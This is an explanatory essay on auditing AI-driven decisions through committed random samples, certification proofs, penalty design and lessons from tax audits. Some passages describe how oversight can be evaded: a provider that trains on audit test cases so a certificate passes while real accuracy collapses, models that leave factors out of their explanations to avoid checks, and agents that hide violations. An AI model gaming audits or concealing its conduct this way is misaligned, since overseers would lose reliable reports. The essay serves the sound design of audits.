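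A lender may prefer to have its model certified once instead of opening individual decisions. Cryptographers have designed ways to do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits to its model and then proves, without revealing the model to the auditor, that it is, for example, at least 95 percent accurate on the auditor's test cases.

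Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such a proof can be valid and the certificate still worthless. Suppose an insurer that wants to deny claims sees the test cases before it commits to a model. It builds a training set from those cases with the correct answers, then adds near copies of each one marked "deny". A model honestly trained on this data answers the test cases correctly and denies almost everything else. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair in the audit although it was almost as unfair as possible in use.

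Proving that the training followed the approved procedure does not help, because the training did follow it. Comparing the training data with the test data does not help either, because the insurer can add copies of the test cases until standard statistical tests find no difference. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found three vulnerable, and another three vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but they rely on the mistaken assumption that a result on one set of cases carries over to others even when the provider has seen that set in advance.

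The repair, called commit-sample-prove, changes the order. The provider first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only then does the provider prove its result. Suppose the permitted error rate is t and the auditor passes any model whose measured error on n cases is at most t + δ. The probability of failing a model that meets the limit, or of passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, is at most

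2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is below 0.1 percent. Halving δ requires four times as many cases. The auditor cannot safely reuse the cases for the next model, because the provider has seen them.

The new order does not fix certificates of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise in training so that a model reveals little about any one person. The amount of noise depends on how much a single record can affect the model, so a provider that copies one person's record many times weakens that person's protection, yet can still prove that it trained the model correctly. Fresh test cases cannot reveal the copying, because the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but leave an efficient version to future work.

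Even a sound certificate covers only the model, so the auditor still has to open individual files to check whether the lender entered the wrong income or an employee overrode the model's decision.

### Judging whether the decision was right

Suppose a replay of application 417,203 gives the same refusal, but a reviewer opens the attached payslip and finds that the system read an income of $52,000 as $25,000. The replay correctly showed that the declared system produced the decision, but the decision was still wrong.

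Few cases are this clear. Two experienced underwriters can disagree about whether an irregular income is good enough for a loan. The auditor should therefore publish the criteria before the draw and distinguish factual errors and breaches of the lender's own policy from matters of judgement. Reviewers should reach their own view before they see the lender's decision, so that it does not influence them.

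Reviewers make mistakes too. AS 2315 warns that an auditor may overlook errors in the documents examined, and that this risk remains even if the auditor examines every item. Overlooked flaws also weaken the audit's deterrent effect. False alarms can distort the result even more when flaws are rare. If a reviewer recognises 80 percent of the 20 flawed files and wrongly flags 3 percent of the 980 sound ones, the total is 16 + 29 = 45 files. The audit would report a flaw rate of 4.5 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

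(0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02

One way to measure the error rates is to mix in files whose correct verdict is already known.

Another remedy is to have two people read every file and a third settle their disagreements. With the same error rates, and if the reviewers made mistakes independently, the third reader would receive about 63 files. The majority would flag 18 of the flawed files and three sound ones. But reviewers with the same training are likely to misjudge the same files, so the improvement will be smaller. The auditor should publish how often the first two disagreed, because frequent disagreement means that the flaw rate depends heavily on who read the files.

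Repayment records arrive months or years after the decision and cover only approved loans, so they cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Nor does a default prove that an approval was wrong. If the lender knowingly accepts a 5 percent risk of default, about 35 of 700 sound loans will default, and a reviewer who knows which ones will easily find warning signs in their files. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they see any outcomes. Outcomes are better evidence about the system as a whole. If 70 of the 700 loans default, the predictions were too optimistic, even if each approval was reasonable.

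Lycklama and colleagues also point out that people often recognise a bad prediction only long afterwards. Their system, Arc, gives each customer a receipt that ties her result to the model and its training data, so she can request an audit later and detect whether anyone has substituted other inputs. For the lender's audit, this delay is a reason to keep the selected files until the loans mature, even if the lender soon deletes the detailed evidence for the rest.

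### Private data in a sample nobody may edit

A random draw can select sensitive files, and the lender cannot swap them for less sensitive ones. The lender can hide parts of a file, but if it freely chooses which parts, it can also hide flaws in the decision.

Committing to each field separately solves much of this problem. The lender hashes each field, such as the name, income or decision, with its own salt, then hashes the results together to form the file's entry on the list. To open the file without revealing the name, the lender discloses the other fields and their salts but only the hash of the name, which is enough for the auditor to recompute the entry. The fields that may stay closed are published before the draw, and a file with any other field closed counts as unopened. Hiding the postcode protects the applicant but would also hide discrimination against a district, so the lender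 could commit to a broader region as an additional field.

Letters and chat transcripts are harder to redact because names and illnesses can appear anywhere in them, so someone has to edit the text after the draw. If that person works for the lender, an outsider should compare the originals with the edited versions, at least for a random subset of the files. Every edited file stays in the sample and in the calculation, and the auditor reports how many passages were removed and why. A fixed list of permitted reasons leaves less room for selective editing than the redaction rights that AI companies have negotiated with their evaluators.

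The auditor can also read the complete files in a restricted reading room and take away only the verdicts. They should compute the hashes there with their own software, because otherwise the lender's computer could display an altered file and report a match. The public has to trust the auditor, although a second auditor can check a random subset of the verdicts.

Zero-knowledge proofs could answer questions about a decision without showing the file to anyone, at least when a formula can express the question, such as whether the committed model gives this score for the committed application. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) timed such proofs for a small credit-risk network with about 7,800 weights. Computing a score took 6.7 microseconds and proving it took 0.74 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long. At that speed,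 proving all of the lender's million decisions would take the computer more than eight days, but proving a sample of 1,000 would take 12 minutes. For a language model, at the 803 seconds per proof that zkLLM needed, 1,000 proofs would take about nine days and a million would take 25 years.

Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a proof covers the model the lender committed to, but the lender may be running a different one. One remedy they list is a hash chain of every input and output served, tied to the model commitment. The lender's receipts and committed list can serve the same purpose, because the proof then has to reproduce the answer the applicant received.

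The proofs also use a rounded version of the model, which can change a result by up to 0.1 percent. For application 417,203, that is 0.0006, three times its distance from the cutoff, so a proof might show an approval where the real system refused. A person still has to open the file in borderline cases like this one.

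## How much a sample can show, and when it deters

Once reviewers have judged all 1,000 sampled files, they know how many are flawed. The public also wants to know about the other 999,000 decisions, and the regulator wants the lender to have a reason to avoid flaws. What the sample shows about the other decisions and how well it deters flaws both depend on the probability that it contains a flaw.

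### The chance of selecting a flawed decision

A rule that tests each decision independently misses a given flawed decision with probability 1 − p. It misses all k flawed decisions with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that it selects at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the lender's audit rate of 0.001, 200 flawed decisions give a chance of 18 percent and 5,000 give more than 99 percent.

| Flawed decisions in a month | p = 0.001 (about 1,000 files) | p = 0.01 (about 10,000 files) | p = 0.1 (about 100,000 files) |
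|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 87.8% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Karamuk and colleagues conclude that random audits work well against widespread manipulation and poorly against a handful of bad items. Audits can still reveal a small problem if it persists. If the lender makes 200 flawed decisions every month and a new sample is drawn each month, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one flawed decision is sampled within a year.

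A shuffle that always draws m of n decisions needs a slightly different formula. The first pick misses the flawed decisions with probability (n − k)/n. The second pick then misses them with probability (n − k − 1)/(n − 1), because one sound decision has left the pool, and so on. The chance of selecting at least one is

1 − (n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − k − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)

For 200 flawed decisions in the lender's million, this again gives 18 percent. The two formulas differ more when the population is small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking the training and running of AI models, which divides the computation into blocks. If someone tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of checking at least one of the altered blocks is about 65 percent. If each block instead had an independent 1 percent chance of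 being checked, the figure would be 63 percent.

Both formulas give the chance of selecting a flawed decision, but the reviewer also has to recognise the flaw. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of flaws, the effective rate is 0.0008. The chance of finding at least one flawed decision then falls to 15 percent when there are 200 of them, and to 98 percent when there are 5,000.

### What a clean sample implies

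Suppose the reviewers find no flaws in the 1,000 files. If a share q of all decisions were flawed, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability is about 5 percent when q is 0.003, so the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of the decisions are flawed. For the lender, that could still mean up to about 3,000 flawed decisions a month.

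The general shortcut is 3/n for a clean sample of n files, known as the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug can still cause such an effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a formula that also works at other confidence levels. With a permitted error α, the upper limit is

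1 − α^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean files and 99 percent confidence, the limit is 0.46 percent.

The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If 100 lenders each had a flaw rate of 0.3 percent, about five of them would get a clean sample, and nobody could tell from those samples that the lenders had been lucky. The limit also depends on how many files the auditor reads, so a system with a limit of 3 percent, from a clean sample of 100, isn't necessarily worse than one with a limit of 0.3 percent.

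When the sample contains flaws, the auditor can also give a lower limit on the flaw rate. If 20 of the 1,000 files are flawed, the estimated rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 percent.

Whether a result counts as a pass depends on which side has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* treats an audit as a statistical test and compares the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose the law allows at most 1 percent of decisions to be flawed, and the test may wrongly reject the presumption at most 5 percent of the time. If the law presumes that the lender complies, the auditor needs to find at least 16 flawed files in a sample of 1,000 to prove otherwise. If the law presumes that the lender doesn't comply, the lender can clear itself only if the sample has four or fewer. With five to 15 flawed files,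 neither side can prove its claim, so the presumption stands.

The presumption also affects how large a sample the lender wants. A lender presumed to comply benefits from a small sample, which can rarely prove noncompliance, while one that must prove its compliance needs a sample of at least 299 files, even if all of them are clean.

A sample supports conclusions only about the period and the version of the system that produced it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from five providers three times over 13 months. The models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A model called under the same identifier a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers changed or retired models at their own discretion, with zero to six months' notice. If the lender's supplier changes the model in mid-March,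 the auditor has about 500 files for each version, and a clean result for either one rules out only flaw rates above 0.6 percent.

### Unequal rates and rare harms

Auditing large loans at 1 percent and the rest at 0.05 percent makes the sample better at finding flaws in large loans. If the two groups contain k₁ and k₂ flawed decisions and have audit rates p₁ and p₂, the chance of selecting at least one is

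1 − (1 − p₁)^k₁ × (1 − p₂)^k₂

If each group contains 100 flawed decisions, the auditor has a 65 percent chance of sampling at least one of them, compared with 18 percent at a uniform rate of 0.001, and reads slightly fewer files in total.

The estimate for routine loans becomes less certain, because each flawed file found among them adds 2,000 flawed decisions to the estimated total. Even if none of the 475 routine files sampled is flawed, as many as 6,000 of the 950,000 routine decisions could be.

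No practical random sample will reliably find very rare harms. Suppose five decisions a month are disastrous, for example because the system confuses two people who share a name and approves a loan that one of them never requested. At an audit rate of 0.001, the chance of selecting at least one of the five is 0.5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require auditing 45 percent of all decisions, which would take 75,000 hours of reading a month. The auditor needs to search for such cases directly, by following up complaints or looking for files on different people who share a name.

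Automated searches can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. Suppose a filter catches 45 of 50 severe errors but also flags 0.5 percent of the other decisions, or about 5,000. A reviewer who can read 1,000 flagged files will find about nine of the 45. If the filter flags only 0.05 percent of the other decisions, the reviewer can read all 545 flagged files and find all 45. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) similarly conclude in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that partial investment in AI monitoring by regulators can cause congestion instead of deterrence, and that when human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

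A targeted search is also easier to evade if the operator can influence what it targets. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses this problem for AI models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the verifier checks only the factors a model reports, the model can avoid scrutiny by leaving some out. In almost all the cases tested, reserving 10 percent of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report was enough to make truthful reporting a better strategy than reporting nothing.

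A share that small may be enough to discourage evasion but too small to measure a flaw rate. If the lender's auditor spent 900 of 1,000 reviews on suspicious files and 100 on random ones, finding no flaws in the random ones would only bound the flaw rate at 3 percent.

### When cheating does not pay

A penalty can compensate for a low chance of detection. Karamuk and colleagues consider a party that gains G if a bad item escapes the audit and loses R if the auditor finds it. With a detection probability of p, the average result of cheating is

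(1 − p)G − pR

This is zero or less, so cheating doesn't pay, when

p ≥ G/(G + R)

Under the same condition, the sanction must be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain. That is nine times the gain at p = 0.10, 19 times at 0.05, and 999 times at the lender's rate of 0.001. Deterring the lender from a single improper approval worth $5,000 to it would therefore require a sanction of about $5 million. If the lender could secretly redraw the sample, the sanction would have to be larger still. At p = 0.10, five draws would raise the minimum from nine to 99,999 times the gain.

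Legal limits on fines restrict which violations an audit can deter. Cen and Alur list a maximum of $1,500 per instance under New York City's Local Law 144. At an audit rate of 0.001, that fine would deter only violations that gain the company up to about $1.50 per decision. The maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which could outweigh much larger gains.

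When cheating is more widespread, the sanction needed to deter it is a smaller multiple of the total gain, because the audit is more likely to expose the cheating. *ReplayAudit* gives an example in which the auditor opens ten of 200 records. If one record is false, the sanction must exceed 19 times the total gain. The multiple falls to 3.38 with five false records and to 1.45 with ten.

These figures assume that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, the condition becomes pR ≥ G, and the sanction at p = 0.10 must be at least ten times the gain. Suppose the lender skips a check on 5,000 decisions, saving $10 on each and making all of them flawed. At an audit rate of 0.001, a sanction of about $50,300 is enough to offset the total saving of $50,000. Deterring the lender from skipping just one check would take a sanction of $10,000, or 1,000 times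 the saving.

The value of p must also include the chance that an audit of the selected item finds the fault. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a design for checking AI computations by sampling parts of them, gives an example for a model with 70 billion weights in which one audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single fault. The penalty must then be about 54 times the gain if the auditor examines every job, and about 537 times if the auditor examines one in ten.

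### The Open Inference Market's model

A worker on the Open Inference Market may be a student with one graphics card who could not pay a large fine, so Lin and Zhang use the worker's unpaid earnings as a deposit. A worker completes λ jobs a day and earns r for each, but the marketplace holds each payment for W days. If an audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all pending earnings E and any bond B posted when joining, and the marketplace bars that identity.

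Cheating on a job brings an immediate gain g that nobody can recover. The marketplace audits the job with probability p, and an audit recognises cheating with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if every job satisfies

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

The proof compares a worker who cheats with an honest one. Both earn the same payments, so each dishonest job adds g and subtracts an expected loss of p × d × (B + E). If the condition holds for every job, no sequence of honest and dishonest jobs has a positive expected profit. A barred worker can return under a new name but starts again without pending earnings.

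Lin and Zhang write the gain as g = γr, where γ is the gain as a share of the payment. If honest work is profitable, the cost a worker can save is less than the payment, so they cautiously set γ to 1. Once a worker has been active for longer than W days, the pending earnings are E = rλW. Without a bond, the condition becomes

p ≥ γ/(dλW)

Multiplying both sides by λ gives the minimum number of audits per day, γ/(dW), which does not depend on how many jobs the worker does. A worker with ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the marketplace can audit each job at a tenth of the rate. With d = 0.9, a holding period of seven days and a safety factor of two, the marketplace needs about 0.32 audits per worker per day, or about one every three days. That is one job in 6,300 for a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day and one in 63,000 for a worker who does 20,000.

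New workers have little to lose, so the marketplace audits them more often. Even if it always audits the first job, it needs a bond of 0.11r, because an audit misses cheating one time in ten. The audit rate then falls as the worker's unpaid earnings accumulate. A new worker goes through about 16 audits before unpaid earnings reach their normal level at 200 jobs a day, 21 at 2,000 and 26 at 20,000.

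The model's central result concerns false accusations. Let f be the probability that an audit wrongly condemns an honest job, and ε the largest share of income that honest workers will accept losing this way. An honest worker suffers λpf false accusations a day and loses E each time, out of daily earnings of λr. The loss is acceptable if pfE/r ≤ ε. Together with the deterrence condition, this gives

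γr/(dE) ≤ p ≤ εr/(fE)

A suitable audit rate exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which requires

f/d ≤ ε/γ

The size of the deposit doesn't affect whether a workable audit rate exists, because holding payments for longer makes cheating and false accusations more costly in the same proportion. If honest workers accept losing 1 percent of their income and d is 0.9, the false-accusation rate can be at most 0.9 percent. If that rate is 0.1 percent, a worker with 2,000 jobs a day needs an audit rate between 0.000079 and 0.00071. If it is 1 percent, no audit rate can deter cheating while keeping honest workers' losses within the limit they accept.

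Nobody has measured f for a live market of this kind. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to BeeNet with settings that make a model always choose the most likely next word, and each of the two models they tried gave identical answers. They note that 16 requests are too few to estimate a false-accusation rate, and that the test does not show whether answers would match on machines with different hardware.

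### Why a large AI company is different

Lin and Zhang assume that unpaid earnings have value to the worker, that whoever holds those earnings will enforce a forfeiture, that verdicts arrive before payments go out, and that auditors do not collude with workers. They also assume that workers care only about their average profit, an assumption that researchers have tested on taxpayers.

A large AI company usually collects its customers' money directly, so nobody holds a deposit it could lose. A regulator could require one or rely on fines, but would struggle to bar a service that hundreds of millions of people use. The company would probably pay the penalty and carry on. Unlike an anonymous worker, though, it can't easily start again under a new name.

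Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show why partial penalties are weaker than they look. In the systems they study, a provider caught cheating loses a fixed share of its deposit. With a share of 20 percent, a deposit of $1,000 shrinks by $200 the first time, $160 the second and $128 the third, while the saving from each dishonest job stays the same. If c is the chance of an audit, α the share lost, S the initial deposit and Δ the saving, the usual condition is cαS ≥ Δ. Over an indefinite period, Shang and colleagues find that deterrence requires at least

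cαS ≥ Δ × (1 + δcα/(1 − δ))

Here δ is roughly the probability that the provider will still be in business the next day. With c = 0.01, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the deposit needs to be only about 4 percent larger. For an established company with δ = 0.9999, it must be 21 times as large. Three existing systems passed the usual test, but a provider could still raise its profit by 1.5 to 8 percent by cheating. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence removes that extra profit, and so would making the provider refill the deposit after every fine.

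The limit on the gain is also unrealistic for a large company. A worker who runs a smaller model saves at most the cost of the job, but a company that hides a dangerous fault may avoid a recall, a lawsuit or the loss of its biggest customers. Avoiding these could be worth far more than the payments for the affected requests. If the gain is 100 times the payment, the permitted ratio of false accusations to detections falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

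The lender's reviewers, who have to judge whether each decision was right, could not meet even the looser limit. If they recognise 80 percent of flaws and wrongly flag 3 percent of sound files, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 3.75 percent, so a rule that punished the lender severely for every flagged file would be unworkable.

A penalty based on the whole sample works better. Suppose the regulator fines the lender only if reviewers flag at least 50 of the 1,000 files. A lender with no flawed decisions would have about 30 files flagged by mistake, and fewer than one such lender in 2,000 would reach 50. A lender with flaws in 5 percent of its decisions would have about 68 files flagged and would be fined 99 percent of the time. But a lender with flaws in 2 percent would be fined only about a quarter of the time, so this threshold does much less to deter moderate cheating.

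*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) also presents a theoretical model in which stronger audits lead agents to better hide the violations that the audits fail to deter.

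## Tax audits: random selection, commitment and deterrence

Tax authorities have used audits for decades to measure cheating and discourage it. They pick some cases at random, which has allowed economists to test how people respond.

### Audits that recover money and audits that measure

Most tax audits are targeted at the returns most likely to understate what is owed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed about 626,000 audits of individual returns in the 2022 fiscal year, 85 percent of them by letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. The UK tax authority, HMRC (2026), credits its compliance work with £48 billion in 2024–25 that would otherwise have gone unpaid.

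Targeted audits reveal little about unselected returns. HMRC could examine only a limited number of claims for research and development tax relief in detail, so it drew a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized businesses. Taxation's *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process* reported that fraud and error came to 24.4 percent of the money claimed in 2020–21, significantly more than HMRC had thought.

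In the United States, the IRS uses its National Research Program to measure compliance among individual taxpayers. The program's traditional method groups returns by features such as income and self-employment, then samples randomly within each group. The first sample, for 2001, contained about 45,000 returns. By 2017 the IRS had cut the number to about 4,000 a year for lack of resources, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office. The IRS's inspector general reports that taxpayers filed more than 163 million individual returns in the 2023 fiscal year (TIGTA, 2025). At 4,000 a year, the program audits about one return in 41,000.

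The IRS now uses AI models to score returns before selecting those 4,000. It selects 1,500 at random from subgroups that together cover all returns, and the other 2,500 because an audit is likely to change the tax bill by a large amount. The second group helps the IRS study serious evasion among high earners, but it does not represent the whole population. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. The number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group. In December 2025, IRS officials told GAO that the program also had low coverage of incomes over $5 million.

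### What a few hundred audits can show

The UK's random enquiry programme audits only about 330 small companies a year for corporation tax, out of about two million that have to file. Neidle (2026), in *Cash is our preferred method of payment*, calls this astonishingly few. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) quotes a comparison in which the UK audits 17 companies per 100,000 and other countries around 100. However, precision depends far more on the number of audits than on the share of companies audited. Denmark has a tenth as many businesses as the UK, but its sample of 350 is no more precise. Canada's 4,500 audits give much better evidence.

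A sample of 330 audits is enough to estimate the share of small companies that understate their tax. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) reports that this share was 55 percent in 2022–23, and the margin of error from random sampling is only about five percentage points either way. The amount of missing tax is much less certain, because a few companies owe far more than the rest. Neidle calculates from HMRC's figures that small companies fail to pay between 28 and 72 percent of the corporation tax they owe.

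An AI audit has the same difficulty if it estimates harm instead of counting flaws. Suppose the lender's sample of 1,000 contains 20 flawed decisions, of which 19 cost the applicant $100 each and one costs $50,000. Scaled up to a million decisions, the estimated harm is $51.9 million. Without the $50,000 decision, it would have been $1.9 million.

Auditors also miss things, and the estimate of what they missed can exceed what they found. The IRS compares the results of different examiners and estimates how much more the most thorough would have uncovered. For 2014 to 2016, this correction raised its estimate of the tax missing from sole traders' income from $34 billion to $80 billion. Officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the correction was too large or too small, and that they couldn't test it directly because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, two groups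 of IRS examiners looked at the same returns of people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems. Auditors of AI decisions have an advantage here, because any number of reviewers can read the same file without troubling the applicant.

Better auditing can make behaviour appear to worsen. The share of small UK companies that understated their tax rose from 20 to 55 percent in four years. HMRC attributes part of the rise to more complete detection since 2019–20, but cannot separate that effect from a real change in behaviour. An auditor of AI systems who changes reviewers or criteria could avoid this problem by having the new reviewers reread some of the old files.

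### Why announced odds are hard to believe

A tax authority that wants people to pay voluntarily has to make them expect audits, but once they have paid, it gains little by auditing them. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose each taxpayer can hide income on which $1,000 of tax is due. An audit costs the authority $200 and always finds the hidden income, and the cheat then pays the tax and a $1,000 fine. If p is the probability of an audit, a cheat pays p × $2,000 on average and an honest taxpayer pays $1,000, so cheating loses money once p exceeds one half. If the authority announces that it will audit slightly more than half of all returns, and taxpayers believe it, everyone pays the full tax. Each audit then costs $200 and recovers nothing, so the authority could save money by quietly cancelling the audits. Taxpayers can see this, so they have reason to doubt the announcement.

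If the authority decides on its audits only after the returns arrive, some share q of taxpayers will cheat. An audit brings in q × $2,000 on average and costs $200, so it covers its cost only if q is at least 0.1. The outcome is stable when one taxpayer in ten cheats and the authority audits half of the returns, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

In this example, a binding rule eliminates cheating but brings in no extra money. With the rule, the authority collects $1,000 per taxpayer and spends $100 on audits, leaving $900. Without it, the authority still collects an average of $1,000 per taxpayer, $900 from honest taxpayers and $100 from cheats in tax and fines, and again spends $100 on audits. For the lender's regulator, preventing cheating matters more than revenue, since a fine does not give a wrongly refused applicant her loan.

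In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (1985), Reinganum and Wilde study a tax authority that can commit to an audit rule in advance. They show that auditing everyone who reports less than a cutoff income, and nobody else, can work better than auditing everyone with the same probability. People who earn less than the cutoff then gain nothing by lying, while people who earn more can safely report the cutoff. The authority therefore audits only honest people, which makes it especially tempting to break the commitment. In *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986), they remove the commitment. The authority then audits low reports more often than high ones, but taxpayers still under-report.

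In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) study risk-averse taxpayers. The best binding policy in their model audits a random selection of low reports rather than all of them, and rewards people whose audits show they told the truth. A regulator could similarly refund part of the audit fee to a lender whose audit goes well.

A government that can't commit to an audit policy may be able to solve the problem by delegating its audits. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that it can give the job to a separate agency whose rewards depend on totals such as its audit spending and the revenue it collects. With the right reward scheme, the agency has an incentive to carry out audits that the government would have been tempted to cancel.

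In practice, the chance of an audit changes with budgets and politics. The IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the year before, after large job cuts, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Audits of partnerships fell by 76 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The IRS also cut its random sample to 1,500 returns for 2020 to clear a backlog from the pandemic.

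### What a binding rule adds and costs

In its *Enquiry Manual*, HMRC tells staff never to reject a randomly selected case because it appears to be low risk, and to examine it exactly as they would any other. Without this rule, busy inspectors would have good reason to skip the returns least likely to produce money. However, only HMRC can check whether its staff follow the rule.

A precommitted sampling rule also lets outsiders check whether the auditor reported on every selected file. If the beacon value selects 1,003 of the lender's files and the auditor reports on 700, anyone can see that 303 are missing. The rule does not make the auditor read carefully, though, or stop a regulator from cancelling next year's audit after twelve good months. To guard against cancellation, the regulator could fix a minimum audit rate for several years and have the lender pay the fees into a separate account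 in advance.

The main drawback of fixing an audit rate in advance is inflexibility. An auditor who sets the rate in January cannot change it when a new kind of fault appears in March, and must keep reading routine files while the fault spreads. According to NPR, IRS head Frank Bisignano has defended the agency's record by saying that technology now lets it target audits more efficiently. If that is right, some targeted audits are worth more than the random ones they replace, although the agency still needs random audits to find out whether the targeting works.

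An AI auditor can choose some of the files without weakening the rule much. If the lender's auditor selects 800 of 1,000 files at random and chooses the other 200, the margin of error for a flaw rate of 2 percent grows only from about 0.87 to 0.97 percentage points. The rule can also include a formula for changing the sampling rate, such as doubling it for the next month whenever more than 30 files in 1,000 are flawed. Both sides then know in advance what will trigger a stricter audit and don't have to negotiate it after a bad result.

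### What field experiments have found

The most direct test of announced audit odds comes from Denmark. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the people receiving the same letter would be.

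Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more income, but only of the kinds that the authority could not check against other records. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish authority, and people hardly cheated on these. This helps explain why most people pay their taxes even though random audits are rare and fines are limited. A calculation based on audit odds alone would predict far more cheating because it leaves out the chance that someone else's records will expose a lie. A credit bureau's count of applications could similarly discourage omissions by the lender.

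Announced audits can also backfire. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) describes an experiment in which 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in Minnesota received letters saying that their next returns would be closely examined. People on low and middle incomes paid more tax than a control group, while those on high incomes reported sharply less. One explanation is that people with good advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start by reporting a low figure. A large AI company resembles the high-income taxpayers more than it resembles a wage earner, so a regulator should not assume that a warning alone will improve its behaviour.

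*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used more than 53,000 randomly selected UK returns to study how people reported tax after an audit. About a third of the returns understated the tax due. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, and the extra tax came to 1.5 times the amount the audits recovered directly. The increase came only from people whose returns had contained errors, and it faded faster for income that varies more from year to year. Advani and colleagues conclude that an audit works mainly by giving the tax authority information that makes later lies easier to spot.

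*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) also used random audits, in the United States, and found a larger effect. Audited people's later payments brought in at least three times as much as the audits themselves. Neither figure includes the effect on people who have never been audited but fear an audit.

From 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency chose municipalities by public lottery and examined how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied 1,949 of them. Some were drawn more than once, so the researchers could compare corruption in municipalities facing their second audit with corruption in those facing their first. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 percent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. In their model, most of the reduction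 comes from fear of the courts and other penalties, and less from fear of losing elections. All of these municipalities knew about the lottery, so the study can't show how much the threat of selection had already deterred them.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on the threat of audits in more than 600 Indonesian village road projects, in which officials could overstate their spending. The government normally audited 4 percent of such projects. For randomly chosen villages, it announced before building began that it would audit every project. Missing spending, measured against engineers' own cost estimates, fell by eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still disappeared.

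### How AI audits differ

A taxpayer usually has only a small chance of being audited. The lender knows that an audit will come every month and is uncertain only about which decisions it will cover. Because the lender makes many thousands of decisions, it can be fairly sure how many flaws a sample will contain and can plan for the average result. The experiments on individuals are therefore better evidence about the small workers in a computing marketplace than about a large operator.

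The tax authority draws the sample itself, and the people it selects cannot check the draw. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone facing an audit may wonder whether the rule chose her or an official singled her out on a whim. HMRC staff must not reveal whether a case is random. In the United States, even an insider would have struggled to repeat the draw. GAO found that the finished documents included a step for splitting the data before running the AI models, but not the method for splitting it. The IRS added details of the variables and the computer code during the review. A precommitted rule would let taxpayers check their own selection after filing, but it would also reveal to them which audits are random.

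The lender keeps the list of its own decisions, whereas a taxpayer cannot remove a filed return from the tax authority's list. But people can stay off that list by never filing. Neidle quotes an employee of a firm that sells tax-filing services, who found that a significant number of companies moving to the firm had traded for years while filing as dormant or not filing at all. Random audits cannot find losses of this kind, so HMRC estimates them separately and with great uncertainty.

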